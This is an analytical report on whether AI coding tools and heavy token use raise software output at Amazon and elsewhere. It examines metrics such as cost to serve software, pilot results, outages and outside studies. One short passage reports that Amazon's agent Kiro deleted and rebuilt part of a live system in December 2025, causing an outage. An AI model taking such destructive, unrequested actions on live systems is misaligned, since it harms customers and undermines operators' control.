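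Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 in tokens. At the prices above, and counting output, $250,000 would pay for about 185,000 runs like the 40-step example, or about 500 a day. Some engineers who direct large groups of agents may need that much, but making it the standard for everyone would mostly benefit companies that sell chips.

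Targets are easiest to defend when they cap the amount of use they reward. A developer can satisfy Amazon's 80% target for weekly use with a single question that costs a few cents. A token ranking sets no limit on the waste it encourages, because somebody can always use more than the current leader.

Even a modest target becomes less useful as more engineers meet it. Once nearly everyone has tried the tool, the people still not using it are increasingly likely to have a good reason, and more pressure leads them to ask perfunctory questions that just use up tokens. A company could avoid this by setting an end date when it introduces the target, and by counting a documented trial as meeting it, whether or not the engineer keeps using the tool.

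## Do Amazon teams that use more AI deliver more?

Amazon has published some evidence that its teams release software more often after adopting AI, especially when they also change how they work. It has not published a comparison of token use and delivery. Its main measures count releases, which are a better indication of what customers receive than token counts are, but a release can still be useless.

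### What Amazon counts as delivery

Cost to serve software (CTS-SW) is the amount Amazon spends on each unit of software that reaches customers:

CTS-SW = cost of delivering software ÷ units of software delivered.

The unit depends on how a team releases its work, according to Amazon Science's *Measuring the effectiveness of software development tools and practices*. Teams that run their own small services count deployments. Teams that work on one large program or release on a fixed schedule count code reviews that reach customers, and teams that add to a shared central codebase count commits.

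Amazon borrowed the idea from its warehouses, where "cost to serve" covers everything it takes to get an item to a customer. In a re:Invent talk that Kazuya transcribed, Bethany Otto, who led the small team behind the software version, said Amazon developed it because senior executives had seen a list of improvements to engineers' tools and asked what the company got for them. Adding up the minutes saved did not work, because the total often came to more than 100% of engineers' time.

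Amazon's researchers also adjust, or "normalize", deployment counts to make teams easier to compare. The company has not published the formula, and descriptions of it differ. AWS's write-up on HKU SPACE's site defines normalized deployment velocity as the number of features a team deploys per sprint (a short, fixed period of work), relative to its own past. Tilo describes normalized deployments as tracking engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, which sounds more like a measure of adoption. Amazon's technical accounts suggest a count of releases. Counting features is different from counting deployments, since one feature may take ten deployments.

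Suppose a team costs $40,000 a week and makes 20 deployments a week, then spends another $4,000 a week on AI. The table shows what could happen to its CTS-SW.

| Situation | Weekly cost | Deployments | Cost per deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $40,000 | 20 | $2,000 |
| AI helps the team release more | $44,000 | 30 | $1,467 |
| AI makes no difference | $44,000 | 20 | $2,200 |
| AI makes no difference, but the team splits every release in two | $44,000 | 40 | $1,100 |

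The team needs 22 deployments a week to cover the cost of the AI. CTS-SW is a better guide than a token count because wasted tokens worsen the team's CTS-SW result. But the team gets its best CTS-SW result by splitting releases, which gives customers nothing extra.

A team may split its releases for good reasons. *Lessons from Transforming Teams to AI Native Workflows* (Cochran, 2026) describes Cochran's work with about 15 Amazon teams that were reorganising around AI. Many began giving an agent one task at a time and turning each task into one small change, which is easier to review. If a team used to release five such changes together and now releases them separately, it makes five times as many deployments but delivers the same amount of work.

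Repairs can also improve CTS-SW. Amazon Science reports that teams whose on-call engineers receive more urgent alerts have a lower CTS-SW, because an alert can lead to a deployment. A faulty release that needs two emergency fixes counts as three deployments instead of one. The researchers acknowledge that this reactive work may not be the most useful to customers in the long term.

Amazon therefore pairs CTS-SW with "tension metrics", which are meant to show when a team has gained speed by letting quality slip. One is the number of high-severity tickets (reports of serious faults) per normalized deployment. Otto's team later limited it to tickets that a person had acted on, because bots were distorting the count. The check is sensible, but it has the same weakness as CTS-SW. If a team with four serious faults in 20 deployments splits every release in two, its rate falls from 0.2 to 0.1, even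 though it still has four faults.

Otto also addressed Goodhart's law. Amazon compares each team with its own past, so a slow team doesn't need to match a fast one, and it asks teams to focus on things they control, such as how often they deploy. That makes comparisons fairer, but a team that starts splitting its releases into smaller ones will still appear to have improved.

According to AWS's *Quantifying the Impact of Developer Experience*, CTS-SW fell by 15.9% in 2024 and weekly deployments per engineer rose by 18.3%. These figures largely reflect the same change, because if the cost of an engineer stayed constant, 18.3% more deployments would by themselves reduce the cost of each one by 15.5%. AWS credits a range of improvements, including automation, simpler releases and AI help with upgrading old Java programs, but does not estimate AI's share. CTS-SW covers only the cost of delivering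 software, and AWS notes that business units have separate models of what the software is worth to customers.

### Thousands of teams and one coding assistant

Amazon Science describes the company's broadest research on the question. Its researchers searched five years of data on thousands of small teams for habits associated with a low CTS-SW. They used linear mixed models, a form of regression that separates patterns common to all teams from differences between teams.

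The best predictor of CTS-SW was team velocity, the number of code reviews a team merges each week per developer. That link is partly arithmetic, because the researchers measured CTS-SW as developer time per deployment, and a team that merges more code usually has more to deploy. Teams with fewer rollbacks (withdrawals of a faulty release) and fewer manual interventions also did better. AI use was not among the three main predictors that Amazon reported.

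Counting only developer time leaves out the AI bill. In the example above, the cost per deployment for the team that went from 20 deployments to 30 would be $1,333 instead of $1,467. An agent that ran all night on pointless work would not change the result, so this version of the measure cannot detect tokenmaxxing.

Otto's account of related research supports the leaders' advice to compare teams instead of individuals. In data on tens of thousands of developers, people who merged code unusually fast tended to return to their team's average. Their team's work and past technical decisions strongly influenced their speed.

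The researchers then looked for evidence of cause. They studied Amazon Q Developer, the first generative AI coding tool that Amazon adopted at scale, over nine months. At the time it suggested completions based on a developer's existing code and comments. They used this equation:

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + λₜ + βyᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

The terms have the following meanings:

- **yᵢₜ** is the output of team *i* in week *t*. The researchers used normalized deployments per developer in one version and code reviews in another.
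- **aᵢ** stands for everything about a team that stays the same, such as working on an old and difficult system.
- **λₜ** stands for anything that affects all teams in the same week, such as a pause in releases before Christmas.
- **βyᵢ,ₜ₋₁** is the part of last week's output that carries over into this week.
- **γXᵢₜ** covers conditions that change from week to week: the share of the team using Q Developer, its rollback rate and its manual interventions. Each has its own coefficient.
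- **εᵢₜ** is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

Suppose the coefficient on Q Developer use were 0.2 and β were 0.5. If a whole team started using the tool, it would make 0.2 more deployments per developer in the first week. Half of each week's gain would carry over to the next, so the increase would be 0.3 in the second week and 0.35 in the third, and would level off at 0.4.

This design is much better than comparing heavy users with light users, because neither a team that was always fast nor a busy season that affects everyone can make the tool look good. The term aᵢ removes the fast team's permanent advantage.

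A causal reading still requires that nothing else sped up a team when it adopted the tool. A new manager might encourage AI and also shorten code reviews, or a team might finish a long rewrite and move to a new product that suits both AI and frequent releases. Neither aᵢ nor λₜ would remove these effects. Faster delivery could also lead to more AI use, if teams try new tools in weeks when work is already going well.

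The researchers checked that Q Developer use did not influence the other variables in the equation. This matters most for rollbacks, because if the tool caused more of them, holding the rollback rate constant would hide some of the harm.

They concluded that Q Developer had sped up code reviews and deployments, and that they had causal evidence that a new tool can lower CTS-SW for the teams that adopt it. But they published no effect size or margin of error, so the speedup could be 1% or 50%, and a 1% gain might not cover the cost of the tool. They also warned that combining experimental results can overstate a tool's effect, and said they were developing a baseline to correct for this.

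The study is therefore reasonable evidence that adopting one early assistant helped, but much weaker evidence about today's agents, which do far more of the work and can cost far more. It also measured the share of a team using the tool, not how many tokens the team used.

### Two fast projects

Liguori reports much larger gains from agents. She felt that earlier AI tools had made her only 10–20% more productive, and her 2026 talk covers three cases in which Amazon tried to find out what more was possible.

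The most striking example is Bedrock Mantle, a new system for running AI models on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers them to customers. Amazon had estimated that the project would take 30 people 18 months, but six engineers using Kiro built it in 76 days.

Taken at face value, that is 540 months of one person's work reduced to about 15, a 36-fold gain. But the original estimate covered more than the six engineers built, because it included moving customers and models to the new system. AWS's write-up gives the estimate as 12 to 18 months, and using 12 months would reduce the gain to 24-fold.

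Amazon bases its claim of a 20-fold gain on commits, which rose from two to 40 per developer per week. AWS also says the team deployed more lines of code in five months than in the previous ten years, but Amazon's engineering leaders have since criticised counting lines of code.

The team was also exceptional. Two of the six were Distinguished Engineers, and the group included some of Amazon's leading experts on the technology. They were building something new, so they did not have to work around old code. AWS calls the project a "controlled experiment", but does not describe a second team that built the same system without AI. The project shows what a few experts can do with agents, but it is not a sound basis for predicting another team's results.

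Prime Video worked on a more ordinary problem, a ten-year-old payments system. Six engineers spent ten days on it under unusually good conditions, with few meetings and no on-call duties. They made 556 commits, compared with a baseline of 96, and the team cut its forecast for the whole project from 90 weeks to 24.

The 24 weeks was a revised forecast, not an actual delivery time. The team made it after a sprint protected from meetings and urgent repairs, and engineers may not keep up the same pace once those resume. A senior engineer had spent the three weeks before the sprint dividing the work into small tasks with detailed requirements. Counting that preparation as 15 extra days of work would lower the gain in commits from about 5.8-fold to 4.6-fold, assuming the baseline period needed no similar preparation.

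Kiro's *Frontier engineering teams don’t just adopt AI tools* lists a roughly sixfold acceleration beside the cut in the forecast from 90 weeks to 24, but the sixfold figure describes commits. The forecast improved by a factor of 3.75.

The Prime Video team explained its gain as the product of three factors of 1.5 each: AI doing routine work, engineers concentrating without interruption, and agents giving them quick access to expert knowledge. The product is about 3.4, which is less than either headline figure. Uninterrupted time, which came from cancelling meetings, does not depend on AI. Without it, the other two factors multiply to 2.25, which is still a large gain.

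### What the 4.5-fold gain means

The evidence from 50 teams in Amazon's retail division is more useful because these teams worked in conditions closer to normal. They had the usual mix of junior and senior engineers, worked on existing code and kept up their ordinary duties. Amazon followed them for most of a year and measured how quickly they released changes to customers.

According to Liguori, half the teams gained less than threefold. The stronger half had a median gain of 4.5 times, and some teams gained more than tenfold. Only about a quarter of all 50 teams therefore gained more than 4.5 times, so the overall median was lower.

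Suppose eight teams increase their releases by factors of 1.2, 1.5, 2, 2.8, 3.2, 4, 5 and 11. The median of the top four is 4.5, while the median of all eight is 3. Amazon has not published the results for each team, but if exactly 25 of the 50 increased their releases less than threefold, the overall median must be below 3.75.

Amazon's accounts also disagree about how it divided the teams. Liguori distinguishes the halves by their results and then attributes the difference to working practices. AWS's write-up calls it an experiment that split the teams in half, with 25 adopting new tools and practices and the rest adding AI to their existing routines. Kiro's page links the 4.5-fold median to teams that reorganised their work, but a summary on the same page credits it to the pilot generally. The description in AWS's blog listing, *Artificial Intelligence*, says only "4.5x productivity gains".

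| Account | How the teams were divided | Who had the 4.5-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Liguori | By result | The stronger half |
| AWS's write-up | By working practice | Unclear, but it reads as the whole pilot |
| Kiro | Not explained | Teams that reorganised in one passage, the whole pilot in another |

If Amazon sorted the teams by result, the stronger half was bound to have the higher median, even if chance produced every difference. To learn whether working practices mattered, Amazon would have to record which teams had changed them without looking at the results, and then compare those teams with the rest.

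The comparison is more informative if Amazon divided the teams by practice than if it divided them by results, although better-run teams may have been more willing to change. Only random assignment would rule out that explanation, and none of the accounts mentions random assignment. Both descriptions of the split could be exactly right only if the same 25 teams changed their practices and had the best results.

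Liguori's version seems more likely. She gives the results for both halves, and Amazon identified the successful habits by interviewing the teams, which suggests it had not assigned them at the start. If so, the interviews are a good source of ideas about what works, but not a test of those ideas.

The pilot also had no comparison group without AI. Amazon compared the teams with their own earlier performance, so improvements in its release systems during the year could explain part of the gain, though probably not most of it. Amazon-wide deployments per engineer rose by 18.3% in 2024, far less than threefold, so a real benefit from agents is still the most plausible explanation for many of these teams' gains.

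### Five habits and a slow start

Liguori and AWS credit the same five habits:

1. **Give agents the team's knowledge.** Engineers write down rules that normally live in people's heads or in old chat messages. When an agent makes a mistake, they ask what it needed to know and add that to its instructions. They also delete instructions that newer models no longer need. The Bedrock team put its code and documents in one place so that agents could find both.
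2. **Accept a slower start.** Teams spend time preparing their code before they expect a benefit.
3. **Let agents work without constant supervision.** An engineer who replies to an agent every minute cannot do much else. These teams give agents well-defined tasks and a standard to meet, such as passing all the tests, and review the work when it is finished.
4. **Settle what the software should do before an agent writes it.** For complicated work, engineers first agree on a specification, as Brooker recommends.
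5. **Test earlier.** Agents run tests on the developer's own computer, using stand-ins for other services. They can then find and correct many mistakes without waiting for a cloud system or a person.

Cochran's experience with his own pilot teams supports most of this, but he is more cautious about testing. A change can pass tests against a stand-in for a service and still fail with the real one. Many teams had relied on a person to try out each change, which became impractical when agents produced many more of them. The most productive teams gave agents an environment close to the live one. Without that, he warned, a team would just get "tons of rollbacks".

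He also said that experienced engineers almost rolled their eyes at presentations by successful teams, because they had been following the same advice for 20 years. Small changes, automatic releases and good tests help people as well as agents. Some of the gain may therefore come from good habits that teams adopted because of AI.

Nearly every team that Liguori's colleagues interviewed became less productive at first. Agents got stuck on vague error messages, lacked tools for some operations, or could not navigate the code, and engineers had to fix these problems. A few teams switched programming languages to give agents clearer feedback about their mistakes.

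AWS tells readers to expect about two weeks of slower work. Liguori describes a team taking two months to prepare its code and form new habits, and Cochran told Amazon's teams that a developer needs a couple of months to become fluent. The longer estimate is safer for a manager planning work on an old system.

Whether the slowdown is worthwhile depends on how much output rises afterward. Suppose a team that normally makes ten deployments a week makes only seven for eight weeks, 24 fewer than usual. If its output then triples to 30 a week, it makes up the loss in little more than a week. If output rises only 20%, to 12 a week, that takes 12 weeks, and a manager who checks at the end of the quarter will still see a net loss.

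This complicates the memo's advice about teams near the 90th percentile of AI adoption. A team in its second month may be using AI heavily and delivering less than before, and its figures would look the same as those of a team that is tokenmaxxing. To tell the difference, a manager would need to find out whether the engineers are improving their tests and instructions or just keeping agents busy.

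The new way of working has other drawbacks. Some engineers stay up late perfecting instructions for an agent to follow overnight. Engineers who run several agents have to switch their attention between them. Junior engineers can find reviewing an agent's code harder than writing their own.

Brooker's point about overhead also applies to the whole company. Liguori gives the example of work that once took 9 to 12 months to build and now takes one or two. If managers still need two months to approve the idea and two more to approve the launch, the total falls from 13–16 months to five or six. Building is six to nine times as fast, but customers get the product only a little under three times as fast.

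### Does this support the memo's correlation?

In the memo that Terkowitz introduced, the leaders claim that both token use and the adoption of AI tools correlate with output. Amazon's published research supports one of these claims much more strongly than the other.

The case for adopting AI is fairly good. The Q Developer study links greater use of a tool with more code reviews and deployments within the same teams, and the retail pilot suggests that agents can bring much larger gains. A team that never uses AI would probably fall behind a similar team that uses it well.

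Asking why a team has low adoption also makes some sense. Cochran's colleagues talked to developers who were not using AI and found no good reason for it. Some had misunderstood the cost or the security rules, and others thought they did not have permission to use it.

But once nearly everyone uses the tools, adoption is a poor predictor of which teams will gain most. Liguori reports that 90% of the pilot used Kiro alongside other internal tools, yet gains ranged from less than threefold to more than tenfold. Otto quoted an internal user of her team's data who had found places with strong adoption "but velocity outcomes uneven". The correlation is too weak for a manager to judge how well a particular team is doing from its adoption.

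None of these accounts gives the number of tokens each team used, so nobody outside Amazon can check the claim. Cochran treats very high token use as a sign of friction, such as poor tools or documentation. A team that fixed those problems could deliver more with fewer tokens, so higher token use doesn't necessarily mean more output. The overall correlation might still be positive, because the team could use the tokens it saved to run more agents.

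The outputs measured are also a problem, because commits, code reviews and deployments are all throughput metrics, which the leaders themselves call flawed. Amazon gives a few examples closer to a customer's experience, such as a retail team that now ships features in an afternoon instead of two weeks, but it gives no figures on whether customers used or liked those features.

Amazon could test the claim properly as it extends the new way of working to about 2,000 more teams, the goal Liguori described for 2026. It could choose at random which teams receive help first, then compare them with those still waiting. It could record tokens, total cost, serious faults and customers' use of new features to find out whether the gains come from AI, better habits or both, and whether they last.

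### Did AI make Amazon's website less reliable?

Releasing more software does little good if much of it breaks. Amazon's retail website had outages during one week in early March 2026. The longest lasted nearly six hours and kept customers from making purchases or seeing prices and account details, according to heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*. Amazon blamed a faulty software update.

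The argument about AI began with the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. According to Rogelberg (2026), the newspaper reported that Amazon had called engineers to a mandatory "deep dive" into several outages, some involving AI coding tools, after a "trend of incidents". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that Amazon had four high-severity incidents in one week. It also relays the newspaper's claim that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

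Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who later told staff not to use AI for its own sake, ran the meeting. Roytburg cites CNBC's account of internal documents, in which Treadwell wrote that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the retail site.

Amazon replied on 11 March, according to Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about the company's cloud business. Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an out-of-date internal wiki. Amazon also said that the meeting was a routine weekly review and that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its claims.

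Both accounts could be right. A "GenAI-assisted change" can include one that an engineer makes by hand on an AI tool's advice, so AI could have played a part, as the internal document said, even if Amazon is right that it wrote none of the code. The accounts also cover different periods, since Amazon's denial is about incidents over one week and the deleted reference reportedly described a pattern over several months.

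Amazon goes too far in saying that the cause of the single AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI." It blames systems that let a user's error spread too widely. Those may well have been the most important weakness, but bad advice from an AI tool was also part of what happened.

The reports and Amazon's denial do contradict each other about new rules. According to heise online, the Financial Times reported that AI-assisted changes would need approval from experienced staff. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI. Treadwell's "controlled friction" could refer to wider precautions that don't single out AI, but the published extracts are not enough to tell.

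Job cuts are another possible cause. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units were handling more urgent incidents each day because of layoffs, the latest of which had cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January. Amazon disputes that too. Job cuts and AI-assisted changes could also make each other's effects worse, by leaving fewer people to review more code.

A separate dispute concerned an AWS outage in December 2025. According to Last Week in AWS, Kiro deleted and rebuilt part of a live system, which took down a tool that customers in mainland China used to track their cloud spending. Amazon described the outage as an extremely limited event. Press coverage sometimes confuses it with the March outages, which affected only the retail business.

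The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* reports that Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. The company gave no data that others could check. A handful of incidents cannot show whether AI makes failures more likely, because serious outages happened long before anyone used AI to write software.

Customers could be worse off even if each deployment is safer. If a team makes 4.5 times as many deployments and halves the chance that each one causes a serious fault, it will still cause 2.25 times as many serious faults. Amazon would need to publish both the rate of serious faults per deployment and the total, separately for AI-assisted and other changes, and weight each fault by how many customers it affected and for how long.

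## What have studies outside Amazon found?

Studies at other companies mostly find that engineers produce more code with AI, and that heavier users produce more than lighter ones. But output rises much more slowly than token use, and only part of the extra code ends up in software that people use. Most of the evidence on recent agents comes from engineers who chose how much to use them, because randomised trials have become hard to run.

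### Does access to AI speed up work?

The best-known trial tested tools that are now long out of date. Between February and June 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. It gave them 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for five years on average, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

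The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. The margins of error ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

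METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the study missed the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Many developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Others could not say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent ran.

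Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for three of them but does not help with the rest. AI saves 15 hours out of 100, or 15%. If the developer withholds two of those three tasks from the study, the researchers measure a saving of five hours out of 80, or about 6%.

An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts the overall speedup in METR's data at about 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% depending on the developers and tasks.

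The largest randomised study tested an even older kind of tool. Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. They gave some of the developers access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time completed code as people typed. Access increased the number of tasks completed by 26%, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that junior developers gained most, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

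Results also varied by company. Cui and colleagues' earlier report put the rise in weekly pull requests at 12.9–21.8% for Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% for Accenture. A pull request is a proposed code change that others can review before it is added to, or "merged" into, the main program. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) lists that earlier report among the field experiments that found no statistically significant change in merged pull requests, so the company figures are only a rough guide.

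There seems to be no field trial that randomly gave engineers access to the coding agents of 2026. The best substitute is Murphy-Hill and colleagues' study of Microsoft, which began offering its engineers Claude Code and Copilot CLI widely in January. The researchers used the records of engineers who tried neither tool to predict how many pull requests the early adopters would have merged without the tools. Over almost four months, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an uncertainty range of 14.5% to 33.7%.

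The researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found almost no change, which makes the result more believable. This check cannot rule out an event that affected only the adopters, such as a product launch. The engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents to older AI tools. The gain was still about 20% in March and April, so it was not just due to early enthusiasm.

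### Does heavier use add more?

*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) compared each of 16,223 Microsoft engineers with themselves over 43 weeks of 2025. Comparing heavy users with light users would be a poor way to measure AI's effect on output, because productive engineers may use more AI. The study also controlled for the hours each engineer spent in coding tools and web browsers, since a busy week could raise both AI use and output.

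Engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of light Copilot use than in weeks without it. The increase was 39% in weeks of moderate use (42 to 164 interactions) and 41% in weeks of heavy use (165 or more). Engineers therefore completed only about 1% more pull requests in heavy weeks than in moderate ones.

The researchers also tested other explanations. An engineer's use of Copilot in programs such as Word and Excel barely predicted their pull requests, which counts against the idea that they were just more energetic overall. A shared deadline also seems less likely, because an engineer's use of Copilot for coding barely predicted their teammates' output. Engineers may still have used Copilot most in weeks when their tasks happened to suit it.

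Murphy-Hill and colleagues found the opposite pattern with agents. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used agents on three days, and 50% more in weeks when they used them on five or more, than in weeks when they didn't use them. However, the number of days an engineer uses agents partly reflects how many days they work. Someone on leave on Thursday and Friday has fewer working days on which to use an agent and less time to merge code. The researchers did not hold working hours constant, so the rise probably overstates the benefit of extra use.

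Neither Microsoft study counted tokens. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, did so for 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, over five weeks from late June 2026. When engineers used twice as many tokens as usual, they made about 10% more commits that week. The researchers' estimate implies that

commits ∝ tokens^0.13,

so doubling tokens multiplies commits by 2^0.13, or about 1.09, and using ten times as many multiplies them by about 1.35. The margin of error for a doubling runs from 2% to 25%.

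Token use varied widely even between weeks with similar output. The researchers sorted engineers' weeks into five groups by number of commits. Within each group, engineers used 39 to 240 times as many tokens in a week at the 90th percentile for token use as in a week at the 10th. JetBrains had set no target for token use, so padding is unlikely to explain the spread.

The data give some support to the Amazon leaders' claim that input metrics correlate with output. Measures of coding activity explained 38% of the differences in token use between engineers, but only 13% of the changes in an individual engineer's use from week to week. Combining engineers' data by team, as Amazon's percentile rule does, did not strengthen the link between tokens and commits.

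Tokens that produced no commits may still have been useful. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that up to two-fifths of token use did not vary with the number of commits in a week. In a separate company survey, 89% of technical staff had used their coding agent for something other than writing code, most often analysing data, brainstorming or research. A team that drops a bad idea after seeing a prototype could save months of work without producing a commit.

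Spending also grew faster than output at a company with an explicit output target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. From July 2025 to April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests rose 1.7-fold.

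Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found the same pattern in data on 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026 (*Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?*, 2026). The 20% of developers who spent the least on tokens each used about $3 worth that quarter and merged 11 pull requests. The top 20% each spent $1,822 and merged 23.

To compare such results, Agarwal and colleagues calculated how much more output goes with ten times the spending. The last row below shows the same calculation for the company with the doubling target, using only the months with both figures.

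| Data | What the comparison is between | Extra output at ten times the spending |
|---|---|---|
| JetBrains | One engineer's weeks | About 35% |
| JetBrains | Different engineers | About 30% |
| Jellyfish (vendor) | Groups of developers by use | About 40% |
| He and colleagues | One company over time | About 50% |

These figures are surprisingly close given how different the methods are, but none of them proves that the extra tokens caused the extra output. At the company He and colleagues studied, early adopters were already far more productive than their coworkers before they started using AI. If Jellyfish's biggest spenders were also more productive to begin with, the extra tokens did not cause all of their 12 extra requests.

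*The AI engineering productivity gap* (2026), from LinearB, another vendor, reports that by May 2026 the heaviest AI users merged code at 2.3 times their June 2025 rate, while the rate for developers who used no AI stayed roughly the same. Comparing developers with their own past is an improvement, but some might have used more AI because their workload grew.

Heavy use can still be worth the money. At the company with the doubling target, output rose from July to April by about 18 pull requests per developer each month, for $814 more in tokens. If AI caused the whole increase and nobody else had to do more work, each extra pull request cost about $45, much less than an engineer's time.

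AI probably did not cause the whole increase, though. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by 46% at April's level of use. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet started using AI, gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers suggest that these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice.

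### Do faster individuals mean more value delivered?

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They compared each AI adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers using autocomplete and both supervised and autonomous agents made 180% more commits and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

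The researchers also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The marketplaces do not include software that companies build for their own use, so these results may not apply to much of Amazon's work.

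Human work that AI has not sped up would explain why the gain shrinks at each stage. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25. (Zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all.) With equal weights, which are an assumption made here for illustration, the formula is

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

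where A is the code that AI helps to write and H is human work such as reviewing it. Both start at 1, so output does too. Doubling A raises output to only 1.21. Even unlimited code cannot raise it above 1.26 unless people also get more reviewing done.

The company with the doubling target ran into this limit. Pull requests more than tripled as output and staff grew, but the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

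He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and the added requests were larger, so people were not simply splitting the same work into more requests. But the reversal rate does not measure outages or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

Vendor data are more worrying. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* covers two years of records from 22,000 developers. Completed tasks rose 34%, but bugs per developer rose 54%. The typical review took five times as long, and incidents per pull request more than tripled. Faros sells tools for tracking engineering work, and these trends do not show how much of the damage AI caused.

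Whether the bug rate rose or fell also depends on the unit of work. If the task figure is also per developer, bugs per task rose about 15%. But developers completed 66% more "epics", which are large pieces of work made up of many tasks, so bugs per epic fell about 7%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, says that bugs per developer grew several times faster than the gains, but these numbers do not support that claim. The rise in incidents is harder to attribute to the choice of comparison.

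DORA, Google's research group on software delivery, relies mainly on surveys. Its 2024 survey linked AI to slower delivery and less stable software. The 2025 survey still linked AI to instability but no longer to slower delivery, according to TechTarget's *Google DORA*. *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) concludes that AI magnifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses, and that individual gains are often "lost to downstream chaos". DORA ran this survey in June and July 2025, before most developers had much experience of agents.

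More recent data suggest that the problem persists. DX (2026), another vendor, found that pull requests per engineer rose 37% over four quarters and that heavy AI users saved more than six hours a week, but it had not yet found evidence that those hours were producing new value.

Some of the time AI saves one person is lost by others. In the JetBrains survey, 55% of those who answered had handled material from colleagues that they suspected AI had generated, and spent an average of 1.6 hours a week on it. Team leads handled such material more often than other staff. An engineer's report of the hours an agent saved leaves out the time a colleague spent sorting out the result.

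### Why do the results differ?

The effect of AI on output depends on the kind of code. At the company with the doubling target, AI adoption raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, which may account for some of the difference. The gap between new and old code helps explain why METR found a slowdown on mature projects in 2025, while an earlier experiment, in which developers wrote a small web server from scratch, found a gain of about 56%.

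Seniority predicts less reliably who gains most. Cui and colleagues found the largest gains among junior developers, but He and colleagues found no significant difference between grades of engineer. At Microsoft, junior engineers and senior managers both gained more than mid-level staff.

Better tools have clearly helped, though researchers struggle to separate their effect from that of practice. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40%, compared with 180% once developers also used both kinds of agent. They also tried to measure the effect of individual model releases, but dropped those estimates because AI use was rising every month anyway, so a made-up release date produced just as large an effect.

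Studies that ask developers how much time they saved are especially hard to interpret. At JetBrains, the typical answer was 10 hours a week, a quarter of a normal working week, but nobody timed the work. METR's first trial showed that developers can be wrong even about whether AI made them faster.

METR's 19% slowdown is therefore very weak evidence of how a late-2026 agent affects developers' speed. The developers' misjudgement is more likely to be relevant today, because even with a better model, developers don't see how long the same task would have taken by hand. Epoch AI finds that a small but growing share of contributors' days on OpenAI's Codex project produce work that would take an expert more than 24 hours without AI. These time estimates are rough because AI models made them.

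Even results from summer 2026 are becoming outdated. During the JetBrains study, a new model came out and accounted for 45% of all token spending within two weeks. Engineers using it consumed about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits. The ratio of tokens to output will keep changing with new models. The human review bottleneck may last longer, but it could ease if AI becomes good enough to review code without a person.

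### What should a manager expect from a heavy-use team?

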